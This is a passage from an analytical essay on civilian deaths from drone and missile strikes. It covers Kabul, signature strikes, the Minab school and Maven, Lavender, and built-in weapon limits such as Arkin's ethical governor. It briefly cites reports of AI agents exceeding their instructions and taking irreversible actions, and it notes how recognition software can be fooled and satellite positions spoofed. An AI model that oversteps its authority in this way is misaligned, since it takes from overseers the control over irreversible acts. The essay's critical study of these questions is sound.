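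In Kabul, by contrast, the people who ordered the strike believed they were saving lives. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, where the United States was evacuating people after the Taliban took the city. American commanders expected another attack, and their intelligence suggested that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

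On the morning of 29 August, analysts saw a white Corolla at a place they associated with Islamic State, and drones followed it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International. Reporters from the *New York Times* later retraced his day through interviews and security-camera footage. He had driven colleagues to and from work and run errands for the office. In the afternoon he loaded the car with containers of water for his family, and the analysts took the containers for explosives.

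Shortly before five o'clock Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home. The strike team saw another man near the car, judged that no civilians were close enough to be hurt, and fired a Hellfire missile. Several children had come out to meet Ahmadi, and the missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Three days later General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it a "righteous strike". Officials said a second explosion showed there were bombs in the car. The newspaper's reporters found no sign of a second explosion. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, admitted that the strike was a mistake and that Ahmadi was unlikely to have had any link to Islamic State.

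Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, then reviewed the strike. In November 2021 he reported that nobody had broken the law, and the Pentagon disciplined no one. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes. Once the team believed it was following a bomber, an aid worker's errands looked like preparations for an attack. He also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that a separate group challenge a strike team's assumptions before the team fires.

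Said had taken no part in the strike, but he was an officer reviewing the conduct of his own armed forces, and his full report remained classified. Some details became public only because the *New York Times* sued. Military documents it obtained in 2023 showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and the deaths of at least three children within about three hours. Officials took much longer to acknowledge either publicly.

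A sharper picture, or software trained to spot children, might have made the team wait. It would not have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber, because that came from how people interpreted the picture. An autonomous drone instructed to find a white Corolla could have made the same mistake much sooner. An order to hold fire while the car was in a family's courtyard would probably have saved the children. But if the bomb had been real, holding fire would have risked letting the car leave for the airport, which the team thought it might soon do.

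### Strikes on people without names

The Kabul team thought it had found a particular attacker, but in Pakistan the CIA often fired without knowing who the people on the screen were. From 2008 it could attack men whose behaviour fitted a pattern it associated with militants, such as gathering with weapons at a suspected training camp. Officials called these attacks signature strikes, as opposed to personality strikes on a named individual. George W. Bush's administration introduced signature strikes in Pakistan, and Obama approved a more restricted form for Yemen in 2012.

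Innocent people do many of the same things. Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that some State Department officials considered the CIA's criteria too loose. The officials said that men loading a truck with fertiliser might be making bombs, but might also be farmers.

Such strikes can be lawful. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013) that an attacker may strike people without knowing their names if their conduct, such as transporting weapons for an armed group, makes them lawful targets. Being a man of fighting age in an area where militants operate is not enough. By this reasoning, whether the strikes were lawful depends on which patterns of behaviour the CIA accepted as grounds for attack, and the US government has not published them.

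Long surveillance did not remove the risk to civilians. In January 2015 the CIA struck a compound near the Afghan border that it believed al-Qaeda was using, without knowing the identity of anyone inside. Obama later said the decision had followed hundreds of hours of surveillance. The strike killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, two aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. They had never appeared on camera because they were indoors.

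It can be hard to establish after a strike who the dead were. On 12 December 2013, a drone fired four missiles at an 11-vehicle convoy near Radda in central Yemen, killing 12 men and wounding at least 15 other people. Relatives said the convoy was taking a bride to her new home and that none of the dead belonged to al-Qaeda. American officials, speaking anonymously, said that the target was Shawqi al-Badani, a local al-Qaeda leader, that he had escaped, and that the dead were militants.

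*A Wedding That Became a Funeral*, a 2014 Human Rights Watch investigation, concluded that the convoy was a wedding procession and that some, and possibly all, of the casualties were civilians, though it could not rule out that militants were among them. Yemeni officials gave the families money and rifles, a customary way of making amends. This suggests that local authorities accepted that something had gone wrong, but it doesn't establish who was in each car. US officials said internal reviews had cleared the strike, but the United States never published those reviews.

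If al-Badani really was the target, the Radda strike was not a signature strike. It raises a similar problem because officials had no such file on the other men in the convoy, and the outcome depended on how readily officials would treat those men as militants too. In May 2013, Obama had announced that strikes outside war zones would require near-certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured. If the families are right that the dead included civilians, officials either did not apply that standard or applied it and were mistaken.

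No sensor could have shown what the men near Radda believed or whom they worked for. Better information about the wedding, or an order never to fire on a convoy when most of the passengers were unknown, might have stopped the strike. Signature strikes work much like strikes based on a target profile, except that they rely on an analyst instead of a sensor to identify who fits the description.

### A school in an old database

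The deadliest of these strikes used Tomahawk cruise missiles, not drones. They hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts them at 168 or more. The same mistake could send a pre-programmed strike drone to a school, because it also flies to fixed coordinates.

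The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. In March Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible. According to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat said a day later that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. The Pentagon opened an investigation that month but had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff that they meant to hold the report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. Officially, the investigation was still under way.

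Outsiders know about the review through Bloomberg's interviews with more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises their account. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

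When the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack, planners had little time to check their lists. They entered the site, still wrongly labelled, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software, which combines data from more than 150 sources. The system recommended it as a target for the first day, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. According to The Free Press Journal, staff remained highly confident that the site was military, although the investigators identified several points at which someone could have caught the error.

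Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, apparently expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. After the strike, the company reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These additions suggest that an automatic check was possible, though they do not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

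A civilian-protection specialist might also have noticed the problem, but none looked at the Minab site, and the rules did not require one to. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. According to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026), all the senior commanders he polled in 2025 wanted to keep the programme. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

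Hindustan Times reported that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike that day. The mission said American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its findings are not binding on any court.

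Other reporting puts less blame on the software. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the last day or two before a strike. They could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone did. An internet search might have been enough to identify the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

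The two accounts are largely compatible. People mislabeled the site and left the error uncorrected for years; the software did not create it. The accounts differ on whether trust in Maven weakened the final check. Bloomberg's sources probably deserve more weight on that point because they knew the investigation at a later stage, but outsiders can't settle it without the report.

Current data would very probably have prevented the strike. Better cameras on the missile would have made little difference, because the error was made in planning. A built-in ban on hitting schools would have worked only if its map showed the school, and a map drawn from the same database would not have shown it. An automatic comparison with public maps could have helped by raising an alarm, provided that someone was required to act on it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports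 that some targeting experts favour such a comparison.

### Trusting what the software shows

If staff at Central Command assumed the intelligence was sound because Maven gave no warning, they showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

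The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, only 59 per cent of the responses from students using it were correct, compared with 97 per cent from those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most followed it even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. These percentages come from students in a laboratory, so they do not carry over to trained officers in a targeting centre. But officers working through a long list under time pressure have even less opportunity to check other instruments.

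The most serious allegations of this kind concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in the Gaza war. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample check that about one in ten names was wrong, but used the system anyway. They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed.

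The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack was lawful. It also rejected the claim about permitted civilian deaths.

The accounts of six officers with direct experience are substantial evidence, but outsiders have not been able to examine the system or the approval records. The two sides may also mean different things by "identifying" a militant, since software that ranks people by their connections could be called a database. If the officers are right, the army's tolerance for civilian deaths did at least as much harm as the software. Even if every man on the list had been a militant, the army would have killed their families, because by the same accounts it often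 bombed the men in their homes.

The Kabul strike shows that people also accept wrong answers from one another. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks software that copies how armed forces already work can lead to the same error faster. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that officers now have very little time to review each target. Both points suggest that whether somebody has the time, information and authority to reject a target matters more than whether software proposed it.

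### Does distance make it easier to kill?

Critics have long suspected that operators kill too readily because they are far from their victims. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN investigator on unlawful killings, warned that drones could encourage a "PlayStation mentality". Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, had already argued in *On Killing* (1995) that most people resist killing at close quarters and that this resistance weakens with distance, though he relied partly on Second World War research that historians dispute.

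Defenders of drones reply that distance in kilometres is misleading, because a drone crew may watch a man for days, see him with his children and then have to look at his body, while a jet pilot may see a target for seconds. In a 2014 study by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, about 4 per cent of the 1,084 US Air Force drone operators surveyed reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than most estimates for troops returning from combat, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators experience the work as a game.

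Operators who suffer are not necessarily more careful. In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for several hours. Analysts elsewhere reported seeing children, but the crew doubted it and kept looking for weapons. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed at least 15 civilians. The American investigation criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional. As in Kabul, long observation gave the crew more time to build a case for an attack.

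The Kherson evidence does not support a simple link with distance either. The operators were just across a river, far closer than any crew in Nevada, and could see their victims clearly. A doctor in the city compared their behaviour to a safari, and the videos on Telegram were edited to look like video games. Some operators may well have felt detached from the people on their screens. But soldiers have also massacred civilians at close range, and in Kherson the crews' own side was celebrating the attacks. What commanders reward or punish seems a better explanation than distance.

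### What could have prevented each strike?

The casualty counts do not sort deaths by cause, so we cannot tell from these cases which cause is most common. The judgments in the table also rely on hindsight. "Built-in limit" here means a limit that the people using the weapon would have left switched on.

| Cause and case | What went wrong | Better sensing | Better data | Built-in limit | Different orders |
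|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: Kherson | Operators attacked people they could see were civilians | No | No | Unlikely, since the crews modified their own drones | Yes, if commanders enforced them |
| Misidentification: Kabul | A team mistook an aid worker for a bomber and overlooked children | Perhaps, by revealing the children | Yes, if it had shown who the driver was | Perhaps, if it blocked strikes near children or homes | Probably, by requiring a challenge to the team's assumptions or a delay |
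| Permissive policy: signature strikes, and possibly Radda | Officials accepted behaviour or company as proof that someone was a militant | Rarely, since the doubt was about who people were | Sometimes | Only if it ruled out targets of that kind altogether | Yes, by forbidding strikes on unidentified people |
| Bad data approved by people: Minab | A former military site kept its old label after it became a school | Unlikely once the missiles were on their way | Yes | Only if its map was more accurate than the database | Probably, by requiring a fresh check of every site |
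| Automation bias: Lavender, if the officers' accounts are right | Officers approved names from a list after a few seconds | No | In part, by removing wrong names | Unlikely, since the army had accepted the civilian deaths | Yes, by requiring real checks and allowing fewer civilian deaths |

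## What limits can be built into a weapon, and how do they work?

Built-in limits range from simple ones that need little more than a satellite receiver and a clock to attempts to turn the law of armed conflict into rules that a computer checks before each shot. Every limit blocks a strike under some condition, so it works only if the weapon has correct information about that condition.

### Six simple limits

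Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to a stretch of road to strike army trucks. The commander can draw a box on the map, and the software keeps the warhead disarmed outside it. This limit depends on the drone's position, which usually comes from satellite signals. An enemy can jam those signals, or broadcast false ones that make the software calculate a position inside the box when the drone is over a village outside it. Even if the position is correct, there may be farmers as well as soldiers inside the box.

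A time limit disarms the drone after a set period, such as thirty minutes. It depends on a clock and on the commander's forecast of who will use the road during that period, and the forecast is more likely to be wrong than the clock is to fail. If villagers flee shelling along the road ten minutes after launch, the drone stays armed for another twenty. Short periods help because people can predict the next half-hour better than the next week. Under the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input.

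A limit on target type confines the drone to one class of object, such as tanks. Its sensors must be able to tell that class from everything else on the road. The limit fails if a civilian vehicle looks similar. It can also fail when the drone correctly recognises a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender, because the tank's outline has not changed.

A no-strike list holds the coordinates of hospitals, schools and other places the drone must not hit. The list has to be accurate and recent, and the American database entry for the Minab school was not. A list of coordinates can't cover a moving ambulance or a cellar where people took shelter that morning. The drone also has to compare the list with its own position, so false satellite signals could defeat both the no-strike list and the area limit at once.

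With a confidence threshold, a drone fires only if its recognition software gives a high enough score, perhaps 0.95 out of 1. The share of strikes that hit the right target can still be well below 95 per cent, because it depends partly on how many civilian vehicles are present. For example, 50 army trucks and 1,000 civilian trucks might use a road. If the software approves strikes on 90 per cent of the army trucks and 2 per cent of the civilian ones, the drone will hit 45 army trucks and 20 civilian ones, so nearly a third of the trucks hit will be civilian. A stricter threshold might approve strikes on 60 per cent of the army trucks and 0.2 per cent of the civilian ones. The drone would then hit 30 army trucks and two civilian ones, but 20 army trucks would escape instead of five. On a road without civilian traffic, neither setting would hit a civilian truck. A single percentage is therefore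 of little use to a commander, and *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article, criticises the habit of treating reliability as a simple measure.

The last simple limit is to hold fire by default when a sensor breaks, the radio link drops or another check is inconclusive. This works only if the weapon detects the problem, so the default isn't triggered if the software mistakes a school bus for an army truck with a confidence score of 0.98. Holding fire can also lead to deaths if the target is a real army truck on its way to attack someone. A drone that is itself the weapon still has to come down somewhere with its explosive charge.

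### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to go beyond such limits is the "ethical governor". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed it with his students under a grant from the US Army Research Office. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe bounds. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a component added between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. The software can propose any action, and the governor either passes it on or blocks it.

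The formal version, with simpler labels than Arkin's, starts from P, the set of all responses the robot could make in a situation, from turning left to firing a missile. Within P is the set L of lethal responses. L divides into E, the lethal responses that the rules permit, and U, those that they do not. The governor must guarantee that:

**ρ ∉ U for every response ρ that the robot carries out.**

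The condition means that the robot must never use lethal force that the rules do not permit. If a proposed response is in E or is not lethal, the governor lets it through. If it is in U, the governor replaces it with a different response that the rules permit or with the null response, ∅, in which case the robot does not fire. It also reports the possible violation to the operator. The condition restricts only the use of lethal force, so a robot that never fired would satisfy it.

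To decide whether a shot belongs in E or U, the software uses two lists. Prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. Obligations come from the rules of engagement alone and describe the targets that the mission requires the robot to attack. Programmers write each item as a logical statement. One prohibition in the prototype becomes true when the robot has identified a target and that target is close to a cultural landmark. A shot belongs in E only if it passes four tests:

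1. The robot's certainty about the target is at least as high as a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. Every prohibition is false.
3. At least one obligation is true.
4. Some choice of weapon and aim keeps the expected harm to civilians within the amount that the target's military importance allows.

The third test is stricter than the law. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should not kill merely because the law permits it. Even when it could lawfully attack an enemy soldier, it must not do so unless its orders also require attacks on such soldiers.

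For the fourth test, a "collateral damage estimator" searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The prototype began with the most effective weapon and moved to a weaker one if the expected harm was too great. A table set the maximum harm allowed at each of five levels of military importance. At the lowest level, the robot could fire only if the estimated harm to civilians and their property was zero, while at the highest it could fire even if the estimate was high. The values in the table were hypothetical, but someone would have to choose the values for any real version.

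### One truck, test by test

In an invented example of how the tests work together, a drone has orders to attack army supply trucks inside a marked area. The certainty threshold is 0.95. The trucks are of low importance, so the commander has allowed at most 0.5 expected civilian casualties per strike, or an average of one for every two strikes. The drone finds a truck 400 metres from a clinic and identifies it as an army truck with 0.96 certainty. The main software proposes to bomb it.

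The shot passes the first test. The truck is inside the area and outside the 300-metre no-attack zone around the clinic, so no prohibition blocks the shot. The orders also create an obligation to attack supply trucks. The estimator then compares the options.

| Weapon and release point | Chance of destroying the truck | Expected civilian casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, from the north | 90% | 3 | Blocked, because the blast would reach the clinic |
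| Bomb, from the south | 90% | 2 | Blocked, because the expected harm is above 0.5 |
| Missile, from the north | 70% | 0.8 | Blocked, because the expected harm is above 0.5 |
| Missile, from the south | 70% | 0.3 | Permitted |

The governor replaces the bomb with a missile from the south. If a bus pulls up beside the truck before the shot and the expected casualties rise to six, no option is left, so the response becomes ∅ and the drone does not fire. If the certainty were 0.93, the shot would fail the first test, and the drone could fly closer for a better look.

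Now suppose the truck belongs to a farmer and the recognition software misidentifies it. The governor applies its rules correctly, but to a false description of the truck, so every test gives the same result as before and the missile kills the farmer.

### Overrides and mistakes

In the design by Arkin and colleagues, people can overrule the governor either to stop a shot or to force one that it has blocked. One operator can stop a shot immediately from the console. Forcing a shot requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior. The operator must first read and tick off every rule that the shot would break, and the system then reports the override to higher authorities, including lawyers. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against forcing shots and suggest it may be wise to omit the option, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

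A companion component tightens the limits after mistakes by keeping a score that Arkin calls guilt, though he does not claim that the robot feels anything. After each strike, the software compares the damage with its earlier estimate. In one simulated mission, a bomb that was expected to harm no civilians killed two and badly damaged a building. The software added 2 points for the deaths, 50 for exceeding the number of deaths that the target justified, and 25 for the building. It then multiplied the total by 0.75, the factor for a mission of medium importance, for a score of 57.75. As the score rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, until it loses them all at 100.

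The researchers chose these numbers arbitrarily, but even with better numbers, the formula would allow a more important mission to have a smaller factor, so the same number of civilian deaths would restrict the robot less. The score also rises only if somebody finds out about the deaths, and in Pakistan's tribal areas outsiders often could not.

### What the simulations tested

Arkin's team tried the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In one simulation, a drone comes across enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers based it loosely on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. They had set the main software to attack every enemy it identified, so it proposed to fire. The system treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which met the conditions of a prohibition, and the governor blocked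 the shot. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a bomb that spared both buildings, though the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

These runs showed that the code applied its rules to the facts it received, but they did not test whether a drone over a real cemetery could tell fighters from other mourners. Arkin and colleagues say they assumed accurate recognition of targets, which was then beyond the state of the art in most situations. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2012, so the assumption is now more realistic for tanks. But no camera can show who belongs to an armed group, as was the case near Radda. The simulations also did not compare the governor with human crews facing the same scenes.

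The team separately tested the software that explains a mission's rules to an operator before launch. An experimenter played a new user, and the software displayed the right rules. This test could not show whether reading the rules would make real operators follow the law more closely. According to Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use Arkin's system.

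### Can programmers write legal judgment as rules?

In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, Arkin said that the law clearly marks out what is acceptable, and that the hard part is understanding the situation through the fog of war. His critics think the law itself is hard to code. In a 2019 briefing for Article 36, Maya Brehm calls Arkin's governor a prime example of an "imaginary techno-fix" and argues that terms such as "direct participation in hostilities" require a value judgment in each situation. A weapon might detect a rifle, but even combined with data on clothing, gestures and location, that would not make the person carrying it a lawful target. They might be a shepherd guarding a flock. Lawyers still disagree about what direct participation means, so a programmer who wrote a rule for it would have to take a side.

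Proportionality is even harder to code. Software can roughly estimate how many people a missile would hurt, but the military advantage of destroying a truck depends on whether it carries ammunition for a dawn attack or blankets, and on whether the enemy has already cancelled the attack. Arkin's design requires a commander to enter the target's level of importance before launch, and the governor then automatically compares it with the estimated harm. This leaves the legal judgment to the commander, and the number entered may be out of date an hour later.

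Arkin replies that a system can hold fire in unclear cases. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he points out that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it need not shoot first when a target is uncertain. The law also favours holding fire, because attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Arkin's reply is convincing for a drone that fires only at tanks on an empty road, because the drone does not have to determine whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities.

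It is much weaker for the farmer's truck, because the software can refuse an unclear case only if it detects that the case is unclear. Here its certainty was 0.96, which did not indicate any doubt. A stricter threshold would prevent some of these errors, but a weapon that refuses most targets is of little military use, and a commander under pressure can lower the threshold again. Arkin's point about self-protection is also only a weak reason to prefer autonomous drones to human-operated ones, since an operator at a distant base is in no danger from the truck either. The crews in Kabul and Uruzgan could have waited without risk to themselves, although they feared for other people.

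In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction when they object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. The duty to distinguish falls on people, so it seems to follow that a weapon with poor recognition can still be lawful if a commander uses it only where everything it might strike is a lawful target. The commander then makes the legal judgment by setting limits on area, time and target type.

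Brehm sees a danger in relying on those limits. If an army clears an area and lets its weapons strike whatever remains, people still there may have to show that they are not targets, even though the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. The "red zone" that Russian Telegram channels published for Kherson was an extreme case of this reversal. An area limit protects people outside the area, but it can leave those inside worse off if the army uses it as a substitute for checking whether they are targets.

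Rules written in advance also remove a choice that soldiers have. As Brehm notes, a person may decide not to attack even a valid target. In Arkin's design, the robot attacks any target that passes the four tests. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledge that they cannot build in compassion directly, but argue that a robot that strictly obeyed the law would show compassion, because the law already protects civilians and the wounded. Such a robot would still attack lawful targets that a soldier might choose to spare.

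Arkin and his critics agree on much of what remains unsolved but disagree about whether more research can solve it. Arkin's list of "daunting problems" includes turning the law into rules a machine can use and telling combatants from non-combatants. The evidence so far supports coding narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on strikes near a listed hospital, and leaving open-ended judgments to people.

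### Limits on a human operator's shot

Weapons operated by people can also have built-in limits. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, software that can cancel a strike a person has ordered. A missile's seeker would scan for the red cross or red crescent, signs of surrender and other protected objects, and the missile could also carry the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. If one of these appeared unexpectedly in the target area, the missile would abort the strike. A person would still choose the target, and the software could only stop the attack.

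Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Arkin's governor, which has to work out everything that is permissible, including whether an attack is proportionate. They argue that such complex reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors, while a short list of prohibitions, fixed in the code, needs much less interpretation. Their case is persuasive within its limited scope. If MinAI wrongly detects a red cross, the missile fails to hit a lawful target, and if it overlooks a real one, the outcome is usually the same as without the software. The outcome could be worse if automation bias led the crew to take less care, as may have happened with Maven.

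An enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Using a protective sign to deceive an attacker is called perfidy, and it is illegal. Galliott and Scholz address this by having the missile abort only when an emblem is "unexpected". If the planners already know about the emblem and have decided that it is false, the missile does not abort. This prevents false emblems from stopping every attack, but the software offers no protection when planners wrongly dismiss a real one.

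Recognition software can also be fooled. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mile-per-hour speed sign. Another team found that software that first locates the sign within the wider scene still recognised the stop signs every time. An attacker might use similar marks to hide a real red cross from a missile. Galliott and Scholz want governments to publish the code and training images so that outsiders can find such weaknesses. They note that adding MinAI changes a weapon, so a state bound by Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions would have to repeat its legal review.

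Another option is to make the emblem easier for machines to read. *A next generation protective emblem*, a 2024 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, suggests one that works across several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. A signal might get through smoke or darkness that hides a painted cross. It could also help attackers find a hospital, and Russian drone crews in the Kherson region have already attacked ambulances.

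Arkin's design has a gentler limit for operators who fire the weapon themselves. If a shot would break a rule, the system shows a warning, and the operator must pull the trigger again to confirm. Arkin and colleagues thought their advice software might also suit remotely controlled robots, although they did not develop that use. Arkin's group also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was a young man with a positive attitude to robots, so the figure may overstate support among the wider public.

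A limit can block a human operator's shot, so evidence that limits save civilians would be a reason to put them on human-operated drones too. That evidence alone would not justify removing the operator, because it doesn't show whether autonomous drones would do better than human-operated ones with the same limits.

### Enforced rules and trained behaviour

Much modern recognition software is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Engineers can keep a drone that runs on such software from hitting ambulances in two ways. They can train the network by showing it thousands of ambulances and correcting it whenever it selects one as a target. Or they can write a separate program that cuts off the firing signal under set conditions, regardless of the network's output.

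Training may work well on vehicles like those in the examples. But it produces a tendency spread across a huge number of numerical settings, so engineers can't point to the line of code that protects ambulances. They can test the network on more pictures, but the next ambulance, perhaps an old van half covered in snow, may not resemble any of them. Later training for another purpose may also weaken the tendency. If the protection is a separate rule, engineers can read it, test it under many combinations of conditions, and leave it unchanged when they retrain the network. Arkin's team chose separate rules and kept neural-network learning out of the ethical components. Their software could adjust its constraints after errors, but only between missions and in a form the operator could inspect.

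A separate rule still depends on the source of its information. An area limit uses the drone's position and needs no neural network, but a rule against hitting ambulances needs a way to recognise them, which will probably be another neural network with all the weaknesses of the first. MinAI combines the two. Programmers write the ban on striking a red cross into the code, but a trained network may have to find the red cross. Engineers can prove before launch that a mission plan breaks none of the coded rules, but the proof doesn't cover anything missing from the plan, such as a bus.

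*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes outside enforcement for AI agents in general, including autonomous drones and weapons. It defines an AI agent as a system that takes actions without a person approving each one. Every agent would be registered to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. A machine-readable legal document would set out what the agent may do, software would check each act against it as it happens, and those responsible could withdraw the agent's authority. The paper cites published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. It also cites a commercial product that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which isolates each agent inside the computer and can quarantine one that tries to get out, using separate hardware.

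Some of the legal clauses in this design are fixed rules, but others need software to interpret them, which again raises the problem of coding legal judgment. Blycha and colleagues list practical testing and a formal account of possible attacks among their open questions, so the proposal is at an even earlier stage than Arkin's simulated governor. The design would also be harder to use with drones beyond radio contact, because they would have to carry the rules on board and nobody could withdraw their authority until the link returned. An authority that expired automatically after thirty minutes would solve part of that problem and require only a clock.

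Outside enforcement does not stop the weapon's owner from removing the limit. When Fondazione Bassetti's interviewer suggested that users would be tempted to turn such limits off, Arkin agreed that they could, and compared doing so to a commander ordering troops to do something unethical. Engineers can make removal harder by building the limit into hardware or requiring two people to unlock it. That could stop a single angry operator, but an army that wants to remove the limit can order both people to unlock it.

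## What has happened when drones chose their own targets?

Arkin tested his governor only in simulations, but drones that can select targets have already reached the battlefield. The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. But outsiders depend largely on what Ukrainian officials found in the wreckage, and analysts disagree about how much the software decided. The evidence from Libya, Crimea and American strikes on Iran is much weaker.

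Some of these drones can also follow a pilot's commands or a fixed route, so investigators have to find out which mode a drone was in during an attack and whether the drone caused the deaths.

| Case | Could the drone select a target? | Did it do so in an attack? | Civilian deaths | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed between UN experts and the maker | Not shown | None reported | Weak |
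| V2U, Ukraine, from 2025 | Probably | Claimed, with little detail | Harm claimed, no deaths confirmed | Fair on what the drone can do, weak on any one attack |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Yes, according to a former minister | Yes, according to the same man | None, according to the same man | Weak |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Very probably | Probably, at least for the exact point to hit | Three | The strongest, though Ukrainian officials supplied most of it |
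| United States against Iran | No weapon named | Not shown | Not stated | Very weak |

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, forces allied with the UN-backed government in Tripoli drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. UN investigators described the fighting in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). In two sentences, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints, the panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other munitions, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons had been set up to attack without a data link to an operator.

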